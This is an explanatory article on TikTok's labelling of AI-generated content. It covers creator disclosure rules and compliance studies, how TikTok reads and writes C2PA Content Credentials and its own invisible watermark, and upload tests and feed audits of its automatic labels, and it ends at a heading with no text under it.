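# TikTok's labels for AI-generated content and its use of C2PA Content Credentials

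## The 2023 disclosure rule and how far creators follow it

TikTok's AI labels are short notices telling viewers that AI made or significantly changed a post's images, video or sound. Creators add creator labels by turning on a setting before publishing. TikTok adds automatic labels when someone uses one of its AI effects, when data in the file point to an AI tool, or when its detection system flags the post. TikTok calls this material AI-generated content, or AIGC.

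In early 2023 TikTok added a synthetic-media policy to its Community Guidelines that required everyone who posts to label realistic AI content. That September it introduced a label for creators and began testing automatic labels. In May 2024 TikTok said the requirement had been in place for more than a year (Fortune, 2024). That month it also announced that it would label some uploads automatically by reading Content Credentials, signed records of a file's origin that other companies' tools attach. TikTok and the software company Adobe both cautioned that these records would not identify all the AI content on the platform (Fortune, 2024), so disclosure by creators still matters. The requirement was still in force in November 2026, when *TikTok AI disclosure policy* (Rodrigue, 2026) explained the rules to customers of the social-media management company Hootsuite and *TikTok adds new AI transparency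 and parental controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported further changes.

### What creators must label

According to TikTok's *New labels for disclosing AI-generated content* (2023), creators may label anything "completely generated or significantly edited by AI", but they must disclose only realistic images, audio or video. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Community Guidelines in mid-2025 as applying this requirement to "AIGC or edited media that shows realistic-appearing scenes or people".

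Minor retouching and ordinary filters need no label, according to *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms* (Kuipers, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology that sorted TikTok's documentation into categories. The documents are harder to reconcile on clearly unrealistic material. Kuipers read them as requiring a label on this too if AI generated the whole video or image, but the word "realistic" in the Guidelines does not obviously cover it. For example, a photorealistic clip of a head of state as a toddler shows a realistic-appearing person in a situation that nobody believes. It is unclear whether its maker has to label it, and the compliance figures change considerably depending on the answer.

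TikTok itself listed deciding when to require disclosure among its challenges in the case it submitted for Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*. In February 2023, TikTok had committed to the code of practice for synthetic media from the Partnership, a non-profit coalition. TikTok's answer was a switch that creators turn on for any content that AI wholly generated or significantly edited, so creators who are unsure can use it.

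Creators don't have to use the switch, however. They can also follow the rule by adding a clear caption, a watermark or their own sticker, and TikTok accepts context in the post's description, according to its help pages. Stanusch and colleagues objected to this leniency because the app cuts long descriptions short, so a viewer may have to tap to unfold the text before finding "#ai" at the end of a row of hashtags.

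The official label appears on the post itself, in the app and in the browser. In June 2025 viewers saw "Creator labeled as AI-generated" when the creator had used the switch and "AI-generated" when TikTok had added the label. David Rand of MIT, who advised TikTok on the wording, found that people across demographic groups understand "AI generated" as intended. By autumn some posts had a vaguer label, "Contains AI-generated media", probably as part of a test.

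Some AI content is off limits whatever label it carries. TikTok's *Report March 2026* (2026), filed under the EU's disinformation code, lists the bans:

- the likeness of anyone who is, or realistically appears to be, under 18;
- the likeness of a private adult, once TikTok learns that the person did not consent;
- fabricated material that seems to come from an authoritative source such as a news organisation, or that shows a crisis event;
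- public figures falsely shown committing crimes, suffering degradation or harassment, taking a position on a political issue or a product, or giving or receiving a political endorsement.

These bans sometimes take effect slowly. One account, realscarytok, specialised in invented news footage made to look like real broadcasts. It had more than 85 million views by mid-September 2025 but became inaccessible only in mid-October.

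If a post's only fault is a missing label, TikTok may add the label itself, according to its help pages. Rodrigue advises brands to label their posts before TikTok does.

### TikTok's own counts

TikTok said in May 2024 that more than 37 million creators had used the switch since the previous autumn. *TikTok's Sixth Disinformation Code Transparency Report* (Greer, 2025) gives totals for 30 EU and EEA countries in the first half of 2025. Creators there labelled more than 8.7 million videos, up 36%, and TikTok automatically labelled about 5.5 million, up 81%. TikTok removed fewer than 25,000 AI videos for breaking its policies, down 53%. In November 2025, it put the worldwide total of labelled AI posts at 1.3 billion.

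These figures do not give a compliance rate, because TikTok cannot count the posts that should have carried a label. An unlabelled AI post is usually one that its creator did not declare and TikTok's systems did not detect. The 36% rise in creator labels could mean that creators had become more honest, or only that they were posting more AI video. The count also includes voluntary labels on cartoons and fantasy scenes that the rule may not cover. Removals do not measure compliance either, because they concern content that broke a policy, and the 53% fall could reflect better behaviour, laxer enforcement, or TikTok labelling posts it would once have taken down.

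### Counting from the other end

Outside researchers have instead collected posts that are likely to contain AI material and then checked them for the label. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms' algorithms, did this twice in 2025. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* reports its audit of search results in June, and Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) followed with a study of 354 accounts. Kuipers worked independently of AI Forensics.

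| Measurement | Source of the posts | What counted as a label | Share unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanusch and colleagues, June 2025 | Top 30 search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland | Official label or disclosure in the text | 58% on 16 June, 41% on 26 June (as published) |
| Stanusch and colleagues, August–September 2025 | Accounts that post AI content in bulk | Official label or disclosure in the text | 55% of about 25,150 posts |
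| Kuipers, 2025 | 6,276 videos with AI-related hashtags, posted from November 2023 on | Official label only | 63% |

The search audit comes closest to what an ordinary user might see. Its hashtags (#trump, #zelensky, #pope, #health, #history and their translations) have nothing to do with AI, yet about a quarter of the results contained AI imagery. Two annotators judged each video without seeing its caption or label. After a practice round, they disagreed on about 4% of videos and discussed those to reach agreement.

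The audit reports that the unlabelled share of AI videos fell from 58% to 41% in the ten days to 26 June, but its country figures do not support this. On 26 June, about 62% of AI videos in Spain had an official label or a text disclosure, compared with 45% in Germany and 23% in Poland. Weighted by the number of AI videos in each country, that makes about 41% labelled and 59% unlabelled, so the published 41% appears to be the labelled share, printed by mistake. If so, the rate hardly changed between the two dates. Labelling varied much more between Spain and Poland, though with only 50 or 60 AI videos per country, that difference may not mean much. Creators were also far less likely to label a video that mixed AI images with other footage (17%) than one made wholly with AI (53%).

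The follow-up study is much larger but much less representative of ordinary TikTok. It covers what AI Forensics calls Agentic AI Accounts, which use generative tools to produce many posts and see which go viral. To find them, the researchers opened a new TikTok account, watched a few dozen known AI posts, and then scrolled the recommendation feed for two hours on each of three days in July and August 2025. They watched AI posts to the end and skipped everything else, so the feed showed them more and more AI posts. The account was set in Italy, so the feed included a good deal of Italian content. It also drifted towards sexualised images of women. The researchers then visited the accounts daily from 13 August to 13 September. For the label count, they used accounts that posted only AI content, so they didn't have to judge each video separately.

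Creators had applied the official label to 30% of these posts and disclosed AI only in the description on another 12%. TikTok's own label appeared on 1.4%. Of the creators, 10% labelled all of their posts, 29.6% labelled none, and the rest labelled some. (These groups add up to 379 accounts, so the percentages seem to cover nearly all of the 383 that the researchers first identified.) Among creators who labelled at all, 22.7% did so on fewer than a tenth of their posts. Concealment does not seem to be the main explanation for missing labels, since 85% of the accounts that disclosed AI in the description did so within the first 80 characters, where viewers can see it. Creators who label only some of their posts are behaving as though the label were optional, and Stanusch and colleagues concluded that TikTok does nothing to enforce it.

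The monitored accounts are not typical creators. Most people who post AI clips do so occasionally, among ordinary videos, without mass-producing them or expecting income, whereas 78.5% of the monitored accounts showed no sign of ever having posted anything but AI content. Occasional users might label less often because they have never heard of the rule, or more often because they are under no pressure to post in volume. The search audit found only nine AI videos from accounts that mostly post ordinary material, far too few to tell. However, bulk accounts had posted 121 of the 140 distinct AI videos in the audit's results, so a sample of these accounts represents the AI posts that people come across in search fairly well, even though it represents creators poorly.

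Kuipers collected videos using 25 hashtags, starting with #ai and adding others that often appeared beside it. Every video in the sample therefore already carried a public hint about AI, and many would have counted as disclosed under the looser count that AI Forensics used. The 63% figure measures how often people who tag a video with something like #aiart still leave the switch off. Some of these videos don't need the label because they only discuss AI tools.

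Kuipers checked 308 TikToks by hand to determine whether each needed a label under the platform's documentation. A second researcher had independently coded an initial part of the material, with substantial agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect). Of the 154 labelled videos, 151 needed their label, so over-labelling was rare. Of the 154 unlabelled videos, 74 should have had one. Kuipers therefore calculated a recall of 67%, meaning that 151 of the 225 videos that needed a label had one.

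That figure overstates creators' compliance, because half of the hand-checked sample carried labels by design, compared with 37% of the full collection. Reweighting the two halves to their true proportions lowers recall to about 54%. This brings the thesis's estimate close to that of AI Forensics, which found some form of disclosure on a little over 40% of AI posts.

Many of the missing labels may not have been required. Clearly unrealistic content accounted for 85% of the 74 unlabelled videos, so if the duty covers only realistic scenes and people, as the Guidelines suggest, only about 11 of them broke the rule. The AI Forensics figures may also count posts that needed no label. More than 80% of the AI content in its search audit was photorealistic in style, but much of it showed absurd situations, and its account study did not separate realistic posts from the rest before counting labels.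 These studies are good evidence that about half of AI posts of the kinds they sampled carry no label, but not that half of creators break the rule. Nobody has yet measured the share of plainly realistic AI posts that go undisclosed.

Automatic labels did little to make up for missing creator labels in the material the researchers studied, so disclosure depended almost wholly on the creator. Automatic labels made up almost 40% of all labels in TikTok's European counts, but only about 4% of official labels in both the account study and the Delft thesis. Perhaps many of them go to videos made with TikTok's own effects, which bulk producers have little reason to use.

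### Whether a label costs views

The available evidence gives little support to the idea that a label shrinks a creator's audience, but creators who expect that effect have a reason to leave the label off.

Kuipers compared videos carrying a creator label with unlabelled ones, using a rank-based test of whether one group tends to score higher on a given measure. The labelled videos tended to have more views. The effect size was 0.11, just above the usual threshold for "small", meaning that a randomly picked labelled video has a 57% chance of having more views than a randomly picked unlabelled one. Labelled videos also had fewer likes and more comments per view, but both differences were negligible, and shares per view did not differ significantly. Stanusch and colleagues found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI videos in the June search results, and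 the account study found no relevant correlation between labels and reach.

These findings are correlational. Creators choose whether to label their videos, and those who do may be more experienced or make better videos, which could hide a real penalty. An experiment that randomly assigned labels to comparable posts would settle the question, but none of these studies included one. Still, a heavy penalty should have left some trace in the three datasets.

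Some creators still seem to worry that disclosure hurts their videos. In the account study, AI hashtags disappeared from some videos for a day and then returned, as if their creators were testing its effect. (Unlike hashtags, the official label cannot be changed by the creator after upload, according to Kuipers.) Viewers were more likely to discuss AI in the comments when the creator had disclosed it, by the official label or in the description, and the link was weaker for TikTok's own generic label. Such comments are harmless to someone making cat cartoons, but they defeat the purpose of passing off invented footage as news. Accounts that do this therefore have the strongest motive not to disclose AI use, even though their disclosure matters most.

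Advertisers are in a similar position, though they have less excuse for not knowing the rule. Rodrigue's guide says that paid adverts are subject to disclosure, as ordinary posts are. Yet in 2026 The Verge's *Why can’t TikTok identify AI generated ads when I can?* described its reporter's struggle to tell whether adverts in a TikTok feed were made with generative AI, even though the reporter spent much of their working time checking images and videos for signs of it. The adverts promoted the privacy display of Samsung's Galaxy S26 Ultra phone, and Samsung had already been filling its social media channels with AI-generated videos.

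One reporter's feed cannot show how common the problem is, but any failure is harder to explain with adverts than with ordinary posts, because TikTok knows who paid for each advert and reviews it before it runs. The review usually takes less than 24 hours and uses both software and human moderators. TikTok's published figures on misinformation in advertising do not show the scale of the problem either. It removed 2,044 adverts in the EU in the second half of 2025 under five headings (health, climate, public safety, elections and "other"), but undisclosed use of AI is not one of them.

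## How TikTok reads and writes Content Credentials

TikTok reads Content Credentials from the file itself, so labels based on them do not depend on the creator to disclose AI use. The credentials follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). According to C2PA's *News*, Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the coalition in February 2021. The coalition released the first full specification in January 2022.

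### From the generator to the signed file

When someone generates a video with an AI tool that supports C2PA, the tool writes a set of statements about the file, which C2PA calls assertions. At least one must describe how the file was created. In a similar example in C2PA's implementation guidance, the recorded action is "c2pa.created". The field that matters for an AI label, digitalSourceType, has the value "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", which means that a trained model produced the content.

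The generator then ties the statements to this clip with a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. The same contents always give the same hash, but changing one pixel gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second clip with the same hash. C2PA recommends SHA-256, a procedure whose output is 256 bits long however large the video is. With a single hash, a viewer's software would have to download the whole video before checking any of it, so the standard also allows a separate hash for each chunk.

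The generator then uses a private key, which is a secret number, to sign the statements and hashes. The generator's maker publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data. The public key does not identify its owner, so the manifest also includes a certificate in which a certification authority confirms that the key belongs to a particular product. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, authorities on its Trust List issue these certificates only for products that have passed a conformance and security evaluation. Files signed with certificates from an older, interim list still circulate, and checking software may accept or reject them.

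The signed package is called a manifest, or informally a Content Credential. The generator embeds it in the video file, which usually makes the file some kilobytes larger.

If the creator then trims the clip in an editor that supports the standard, the editor adds a second manifest, which records that the editor opened an existing file and made a cut, and lists the original clip as the "parent". The statement that AI made the video remains in the parent's manifest, so software that reads only the newest manifest could miss it.

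### What a valid signature proves

To check the clip, software recomputes the hash, tests the signature against the public key, and looks up who issued the certificate. If these checks pass, the signature shows which product signed the manifest and that neither the clip nor the manifest has changed since it was signed. It does not normally show who typed the prompt, because C2PA left personal identity out of the core standard to protect privacy.

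A valid credential does not show that the content is true. A C2PA explainer warns that provenance information "alone cannot tell you whether the digital content is true". A valid credential on the flood clip shows which generator made it. A phone recording of a staged argument could carry an equally valid credential.

C2PA is right that breaking current cryptography is infeasible, but too optimistic in concluding that faking credentials is infeasible too, because the products that hold the signing keys can have flaws. In 2025, a flaw in the software of Nikon's Z6III camera let a user combine inauthentic images with real photographs and still get a valid signature, and Nikon revoked the certificates. For AI labels, removing credentials is a bigger concern than forging them, because someone who wants to pass off the flood clip as news can just delete the manifest.

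Deleting a manifest can conceal that content is AI-generated because the standard is voluntary, so a missing manifest doesn't show how the content was made. Most ordinary phone footage has no manifest either. C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without credentials.

### The launch in May 2024

TikTok began reading manifests on 9 May 2024. Its announcement, *Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy* (2024), covered images and videos, with audio-only content "coming soon". ABC News' *TikTok to automatically label AI-generated content* reported that the feature would reach all users worldwide over the following weeks. TikTok warned that the increase in automatic labels "may be gradual at first", since it could label only files that arrived with the metadata. The number of such files depended on the companies that make AI tools. OpenAI,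 for example, had joined C2PA's Steering Committee only two days earlier.

TikTok called itself the first video-sharing platform to implement Content Credentials. *A step closer to social media consumers*, from the Content Authenticity Initiative, made the broader claim that TikTok was the first "major social media platform" to support the standard. The Initiative is an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard, and TikTok joined it at the same time. Both claims are about Content Credentials rather than AI labels in general, which TikTok had been using since 2023. Other platforms were also working on the problem. Twitter had joined C2PA in 2021, though members don't necessarily read Content Credentials on their platforms. Fortune reported at the time of TikTok's launch that Meta had announced in February 2024 that it was working with industry partners on common technical standards for identifying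 AI images.

TikTok has disclosed much less about its own checks than C2PA has about the standard. In 2024, it said that its systems use the metadata to recognise AI content instantly. Its Transparency Center page, *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content*, repeats this without explaining the procedure. TikTok has not disclosed which certificates it trusts, whether it labels a file when the signature or hash fails, or whether it looks for an AI-made parent behind the newest manifest.

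These choices affect which posts get a label. If the creator crops the flood clip in software that keeps the old manifest without updating it, the hash no longer matches. If TikTok reads the AI field anyway, it labels the clip correctly, but a hoaxer could also discredit genuine footage by pasting an AI manifest into it. Requiring a valid hash and signature would prevent this hoax, but the cropped clip would lose its correct label. If TikTok also trusted only the current list of certificate issuers, it would ignore AI files signed under the interim list. Outsiders can learn some of this through upload tests, but they cannot easily distinguish a failed check from one that TikTok never ran.

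### Credentials that TikTok writes

At the launch TikTok also promised to attach its own credentials to content "over the coming months", and to keep them on downloaded copies. A viewer could then put a downloaded file into C2PA's public Verify tool and learn when, where and how someone had made or edited it. Another platform that reads the standard could label the file automatically, as TikTok does with other companies' files.

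By November 2025 TikTok said it already did this. *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025) commits the company to keep adding credentials to AI content "made on TikTok". The flood clip came from an outside generator, so the commitment does not clearly cover it, even though TikTok may have read its manifest and labelled the post.

Keeping the outside generator's record would take extra work. Platforms usually make new versions of an uploaded video at different sizes and qualities. Their data differs from the original, so the hash in the original manifest doesn't match them. If TikTok copied that manifest into the new versions, the credential would fail validation. To preserve the history, TikTok would have to write a new manifest for each version, declare the change and list the generator's file as the parent.

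### What happens when the metadata disappears

A few days later, a second user downloads the flood clip, crops out the corner, adds music in an ordinary editing app and posts it again. If the app does not support C2PA, it will probably write a new file without the manifest. The clip will look almost the same, but TikTok will have no manifest to read. A screen recording also loses the manifest, because it copies the picture but not the data attached to the file.

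Removing Content Credentials requires no skill or bad intent. C2PA's guidance acknowledges that platforms and software that don't support the standard routinely remove or corrupt metadata, and that this is common on social media. In *Robust AIGC Provenance with Invisible Watermarking*, Haoqi Wu, who presented TikTok's approach at a developers' conference in July 2026, called metadata-based methods "trivially removable by file re-encoding or simple editing".

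C2PA's remedy is called durable Content Credentials. The creator's software embeds an invisible watermark in the picture, containing only an identifier, and stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository. If a file arrives without its manifest, software reading the file can use the identifier to look up the stored copy. The manifest can also hold a fingerprint, a compact description of how the content looks or sounds. Comparing the fingerprint with the file helps stop someone from copying a watermark onto an unrelated video. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint still roughly matches after compression or resizing. Adobe's Dana Rao was referring to these layers when he told Fortune in 2024 that the standard has "three levels of security".

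The remedy is optional, so a generator that only embeds a manifest still meets the basic requirements. Its videos lose their recorded history when someone removes the manifest.

### A watermark that only TikTok can read

In November 2025 TikTok announced its own invisible watermark, explaining that labels can be lost when content is re-uploaded or edited. It said that over the following weeks it would start adding the watermark to AI content made with TikTok tools such as AI Editor Pro and to uploads that arrive with Content Credentials.

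The flood clip belongs to the latter group. On first upload, TikTok reads the generator's manifest, applies the label and hides a watermark in the video. When the second user posts the cropped copy, the manifest is gone, but TikTok can still detect the watermark and label the copy. This works only if the manifest survived until the first upload. If the original creator had passed the clip through an incompatible editor before posting it, TikTok would have found no credentials and had no reason to add a watermark.

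According to Wu, the watermark is embedded in the pixels, which makes it far more robust than metadata against cropping, compression, changes of resolution and circulation through social media. By July 2026, TikTok was watermarking millions of AI items a day and using the marks to recognise AI content that people had made on TikTok and then uploaded again. The robustness claim is plausible, since robustness is the main reason to use watermarks, but Wu's abstract gives no rate of missed or false detections, so it is hard to judge how much editing the mark survives.

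TikTok described its watermark as one "that only we can read", whereas anyone with the right software can read a manifest and check its signature without TikTok's help. If someone uploads the cropped flood clip to YouTube or emails it to a newsroom, neither YouTube nor the journalist can use the watermark. Outside researchers also cannot measure how often TikTok's detector is wrong.

TikTok said that allowing only its own systems to read the watermark makes it harder for others to remove. This is plausible, because with a public detector a person could keep altering a video slightly and checking it until the detector found nothing. But a watermark can be durable without being completely secret. C2PA keeps a list of watermarking methods and has specified a common interface that different organisations' software can use to look up lost manifests. Wu said TikTok's watermark can also serve as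 a backup for retrieving lost manifests, so the company seems to have built part of such a system. However, other organisations cannot use the watermark to start a lookup while only TikTok can read it.

On balance, the watermark improves labeling inside TikTok but does little for people outside it, who most need help with copies whose credentials have been stripped. It doesn't affect files that still have credentials, because TikTok said it would continue to read and write Content Credentials.

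### Labels, totals and a public checker

When an AI video has neither a manifest nor a watermark, TikTok relies on its own detection models, which look for signs of AI in the content. These models can miss AI content or flag content made without AI, whereas a manifest contains an explicit record from the tool that made the file. TikTok also searches for clips and keywords connected with known AI content, and takes alerts from experts, fact-checkers and users. When it identifies a misleading clip that breaks its rules, it tries to detect similar versions automatically.

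In the year to November 2025, TikTok began showing whether a label came from the creator, from TikTok's detection or from the use of a TikTok AI tool. TikTok's description of the change does not list Content Credentials as a separate category. A viewer who sees an automatic label on the flood clip may therefore be unable to tell whether it is based on the generator's signed statement or on a model's estimate, which deserve different degrees of confidence.

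TikTok's global totals have the same gap. According to C2PA (2026), the count rose from 1.3 billion in November 2025 to over 3 billion pieces of content by late July 2026. *TikTok dévoile deux nouveaux outils de détection d'IA générative* (Phelippeaux, 2026) reported that by 19 November TikTok put the figure at more than 5 billion videos. If these totals are taken at face value, TikTok labelled about 1.7 billion items in the eight months to July and another 2 billion in the next four, more than doubling the monthly rate.

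| Date | Reported total | Average added per month since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Over 1.3 billion videos | – |
| July 2026 | Over 3 billion pieces of content | About 0.2 billion |
| November 2026 | Over 5 billion videos | About 0.5 billion |

The rates are rough, since each total is a minimum and the July figure may count still images that the others leave out. They also combine all methods. C2PA attributed the 3 billion to Content Credentials, invisible watermarks, creator education and labelling tools together, and neither C2PA nor TikTok has published a figure for credentials alone. The acceleration could reflect better detection, more watermarks or more AI video, so it is not evidence that the C2PA standard is working well, although the 3 billion figure appeared in a C2PA press release celebrating TikTok's use of the standard.

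That release marked TikTok's promotion from General Member to a seat on C2PA's Steering Committee. TikTok had announced the move on 10 July, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). The headline is a little misleading, because TikTok had been a member since 2024. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon had joined the committee that year. The seat gives TikTok a say in the standard's technical direction, which it could use to push for manifests that survive re-uploading. The promotion does not certify how well TikTok reads or preserves credentials today.

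Since 19 November 2026, people have been able to check whether an image or video was made or edited with TikTok's AI features by uploading it to a page in TikTok's Transparency Center, without a TikTok account. The tool looks for Content Credentials and for the invisible watermark, which TikTok calls VeraDura, according to Sina's *TikTok上线AI深度伪造检测工具，为创造者推出“肖像检测”功能* (2026). Sam Gregory, executive director of the human rights organisation Witness, had asked for something similar at the 2024 launch, when he told ABC News that companies should provide classifiers for content made with their own tools.

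The tool lets a journalist check content for the watermark, which wasn't possible a year earlier, but only through TikTok. It may also let people who want to remove the watermark test their attempts, unless TikTok limits repeated checks.

The larger limit is that the tool, as Hutchinson and Phelippeaux both describe it, recognises only content from TikTok's own AI features. A positive result is therefore useful, but after a negative one the video could still be real, come from another company's generator, or have lost its marks. TikTok may have read the flood clip's credentials, watermarked it and labelled it in the feed, but a journalist who saves the clip and submits it to the checker should still get no match, because it was not made with TikTok's AI.

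## How well automatic labelling works in tests and in the feed

Researchers can measure automatic labelling most directly by posting files they know to be AI-generated, leaving the creator label off, and checking whether the platform adds its own. Four such upload tests between October 2025 and September 2026 included TikTok. In the first, TikTok labelled none of the files made with outside tools, and in the last it labelled 10 of 17 files.

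### Three tests from October 2025 to March 2026

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran the first large test in October 2025. Over three weeks, Alexios Mantzarlis and Nasha Dutta published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them (33%). Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled content from its in-app tool but none of the other AI videos, although it had announced 17 months earlier that it was starting to read other companies' Content Credentials. TikTok, Meta and Pinterest declined to comment on the record but did not dispute the findings.

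The generators could have been at fault if their files had arrived without credentials. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), published the same month, ruled this out for one file. Reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials issued by OpenAI, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. TikTok showed no label. Only YouTube disclosed anything, but viewers had to open the description to see it, and the wording ("Altered or synthetic content") did not mention AI. All eight platforms stripped the credentials from the video.

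For Indicator's second audit, in March 2026, Mantzarlis made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms as before. TikTok labelled about a third, so by then it was recognising some content from outside tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube roughly 50%, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. Whether a post got a label depended on the tool, the platform and the device used to upload it. The device may have mattered because phone apps and browsers process files differently before sending them, and some lose the metadata.

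IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explained some of the gaps in labelling. TikTok did not recognise Meta AI's images because they carried ordinary metadata instead of a signed manifest. Pinterest could read OpenAI's manifests but not Google's because the two companies followed different versions of the C2PA standard.

### Seventeen files in September 2026

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test, because the researchers recorded which signals each file contained before they uploaded it. On 21 September they asked ten popular AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools offered only one of the two, so there were 17 files. The researchers posted them from an empty account and checked for labels after 24 hours. TikTok had labelled 10 of the 17 (59%), Instagram 14, X 7, and YouTube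 5 of the 8 videos.

| Signal in the file | TikTok labelled | TikTok missed |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable Content Credentials (11 files) | CapCut image and video, Grok image and video, Gemini image and video, Adobe video | OpenAI image and video, Adobe image, Runway image |
| Ordinary metadata only (4 files) | Meta AI image, HappyHorse video, Kling video | Kling image |
| No machine-readable signal (2 files) | None | Luma image and video |

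Only two of the seven misses were the generator's fault. Luma's files had a visible watermark but no machine-readable marker. TikTok could still have identified them with its detection models. Instagram labelled the Luma image and YouTube labelled the Luma video, presumably using a similar method.

The other five files contained signals that TikTok failed to read or chose not to act on. OpenAI's two are the clearest case. A public checking tool verified the credentials in both, and Instagram and X labelled both. TikTok may have read the manifests and rejected them, for example because it did not trust the certificate. But the Kling video makes this less likely. It had no verifiable credentials, only a metadata field marking it as AI-generated, which anyone can write into a file. If that field triggered the label, TikTok accepts unsigned data, and it would be odd for it to then turn down a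 signed manifest over its certificate. (TikTok's detection models could also have caught the Kling video, in which case this argument fails.)

A fault in reading the manifests therefore seems more likely. It could be a version mismatch like Pinterest's in March, but in the opposite direction, since TikTok labelled both Gemini files and neither of OpenAI's. The problem may be old, because TikTok had also missed the Post's Sora video eleven months earlier. By September 2026 TikTok and OpenAI both sat on C2PA's Steering Committee, where they could have discussed the problem.

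TikTok also labelled a larger share of videos (6 of 8) than images (4 of 9). Adobe and Kling each supplied a video and an image carrying the same kind of signal, and TikTok labelled both videos but neither image. Perhaps it processes photo posts with separate software that recognises fewer signals. Visible watermarks don't explain the difference, because both of Kling's files had one.

The March and September tests used different tools, so they don't show that TikTok's success rate nearly doubled. TikTok may have started reading the ordinary metadata that Meta uses, since it labelled a Meta AI image in September after failing to recognise such images in March. But in September it labelled three of the five files from the three companies that Indicator had tested, which is too few files to establish a trend. Each of the 17 files in the September test accounts for almost six percentage points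 of the overall rate, and the test used one prompt, one account and a single date.

### What survives a download

Before deleting their posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded copies and checked them again for provenance signals. The platforms had removed most of the original signals. Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could still detect the rest, such as Google's invisible watermark, SynthID.

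Unlike the other platforms, TikTok consistently wrote its own AI labels into downloaded files, both in the metadata and as Content Credentials that the public tool could read. Most of the files it labelled came from other companies' generators, so TikTok apparently does this for outside content as well as content made with its own tools.

When TikTok fails to recognise a file as AI-generated, as it did with OpenAI's video, the downloaded copy may have less provenance information than the original, because TikTok strips the generator's manifest and adds no label of its own.

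### Labels in the feed

Upload tests show labelling under favourable conditions because the files come straight from the generator, whereas clips in the feed may already have lost their metadata. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August 2026. They used new accounts and searched for 15 keywords related to social and political risks, such as "war", "trump" and "migrants", and five about AI, such as "aigenerated".

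Of the 2,805 TikTok posts, 21% had an AI label, including 50% of the posts from the AI keywords and 11% of those from the risk keywords. These figures don't measure TikTok's accuracy, since nobody knows how many of the posts contained AI-generated content. The overall 21% depends heavily on the choice of keywords, because the AI keywords supplied about a quarter of the posts and well over half of the labelled ones.

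Creators had applied 37% of the labels, and TikTok had applied most of the rest. In the 2025 studies by Stanusch and colleagues and by Kuipers, automatic labels were only about 4% of the official labels on TikTok. The samples differ, but the gap is so wide that automatic labelling has probably grown a great deal. TikTok may also have added labels to older posts, as Rijsbosch and colleagues suggested after finding labels on posts from earlier years.

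To find out how many labels were missing, the researchers examined a random subsample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform. They looked for deepfakes, which they defined broadly as realistic generated or manipulated images and videos that could pass as authentic. Pairs of annotators agreed on 84% of posts and settled the rest by discussion. Among the 400 posts from the risk keywords, they identified 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had an official label.

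The 14 include both creator and automatic labels, because X and YouTube do not reveal who applied a label. Automatic labelling alone therefore reached at most a third of these deepfakes. Deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views, so the unlabelled ones were widely seen too if they were typical. When the researchers checked again two to four weeks after collecting the posts, three of the TikTok deepfakes had disappeared, two of them unlabelled. It is unclear whether TikTok or the creators deleted them.

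The 33% is a rough estimate for four platforms together. With only 43 deepfakes, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 20% to 47%, and the keyword search used to find the posts does not guarantee a random sample of risky content. The average of about 11 deepfakes per platform is too few to show whether TikTok does better or worse than its competitors. The 33% could also be too high, because the annotators counted a post as AI-generated only when they saw clear signs of it and may have missed the most convincing fakes.

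### Authentic posts labelled as AI

None of the four upload tests included authentic files, so a platform that put an AI label on everything would have scored 100%. Neither TikTok nor any of these researchers has published how often TikTok labels authentic or lightly edited posts as AI-generated. Kuipers found that unnecessary labels were rare, but creators had applied nearly all the labels in that collection.

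Rijsbosch and colleagues found five AI-labelled posts in which their annotators saw no clear signs of AI, even after long inspection. They took these as a hint that their own method had missed sophisticated fakes. That is plausible, because a platform can read signals that people cannot see, but some of the five labels could equally be false. Hoaxers could also trigger false labels deliberately, which would be very easy if TikTok does accept unsigned metadata.

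A correct label can still mislead viewers about lightly edited content. By August 2026 TikTok's automatic label read "Contains AI-generated media". Tapping it on a phone opened an explanation that sometimes specified "AI-modified" or "AI-generated" and sometimes gave no further detail. Viewers who don't tap therefore see the same words on a real photograph with one AI-altered detail as on a wholly synthetic scene.

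Ide, Park and colleagues (2025) reported in *Signals of Provenance* that TikTok's labels are permanent once applied, whether by the creator or automatically, so creators may have little recourse if a label is wrong. YouTube makes what seems a sensible distinction, letting creators remove labels that come from its internal detection system but not those based on more reliable signals.

False labels can make people distrust genuine content. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that readers distrust headlines with such a label even when the headlines are true or written by people. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed participants a genuine recording of an actor playing an official who admitted to a bribe. Without a warning, 90% judged the official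 guilty because of the video, compared with 66% when the researchers falsely described it as a deepfake. In a similar experiment with a different video, the drop was much smaller, from 83% to 79%.

### What labels do to viewers

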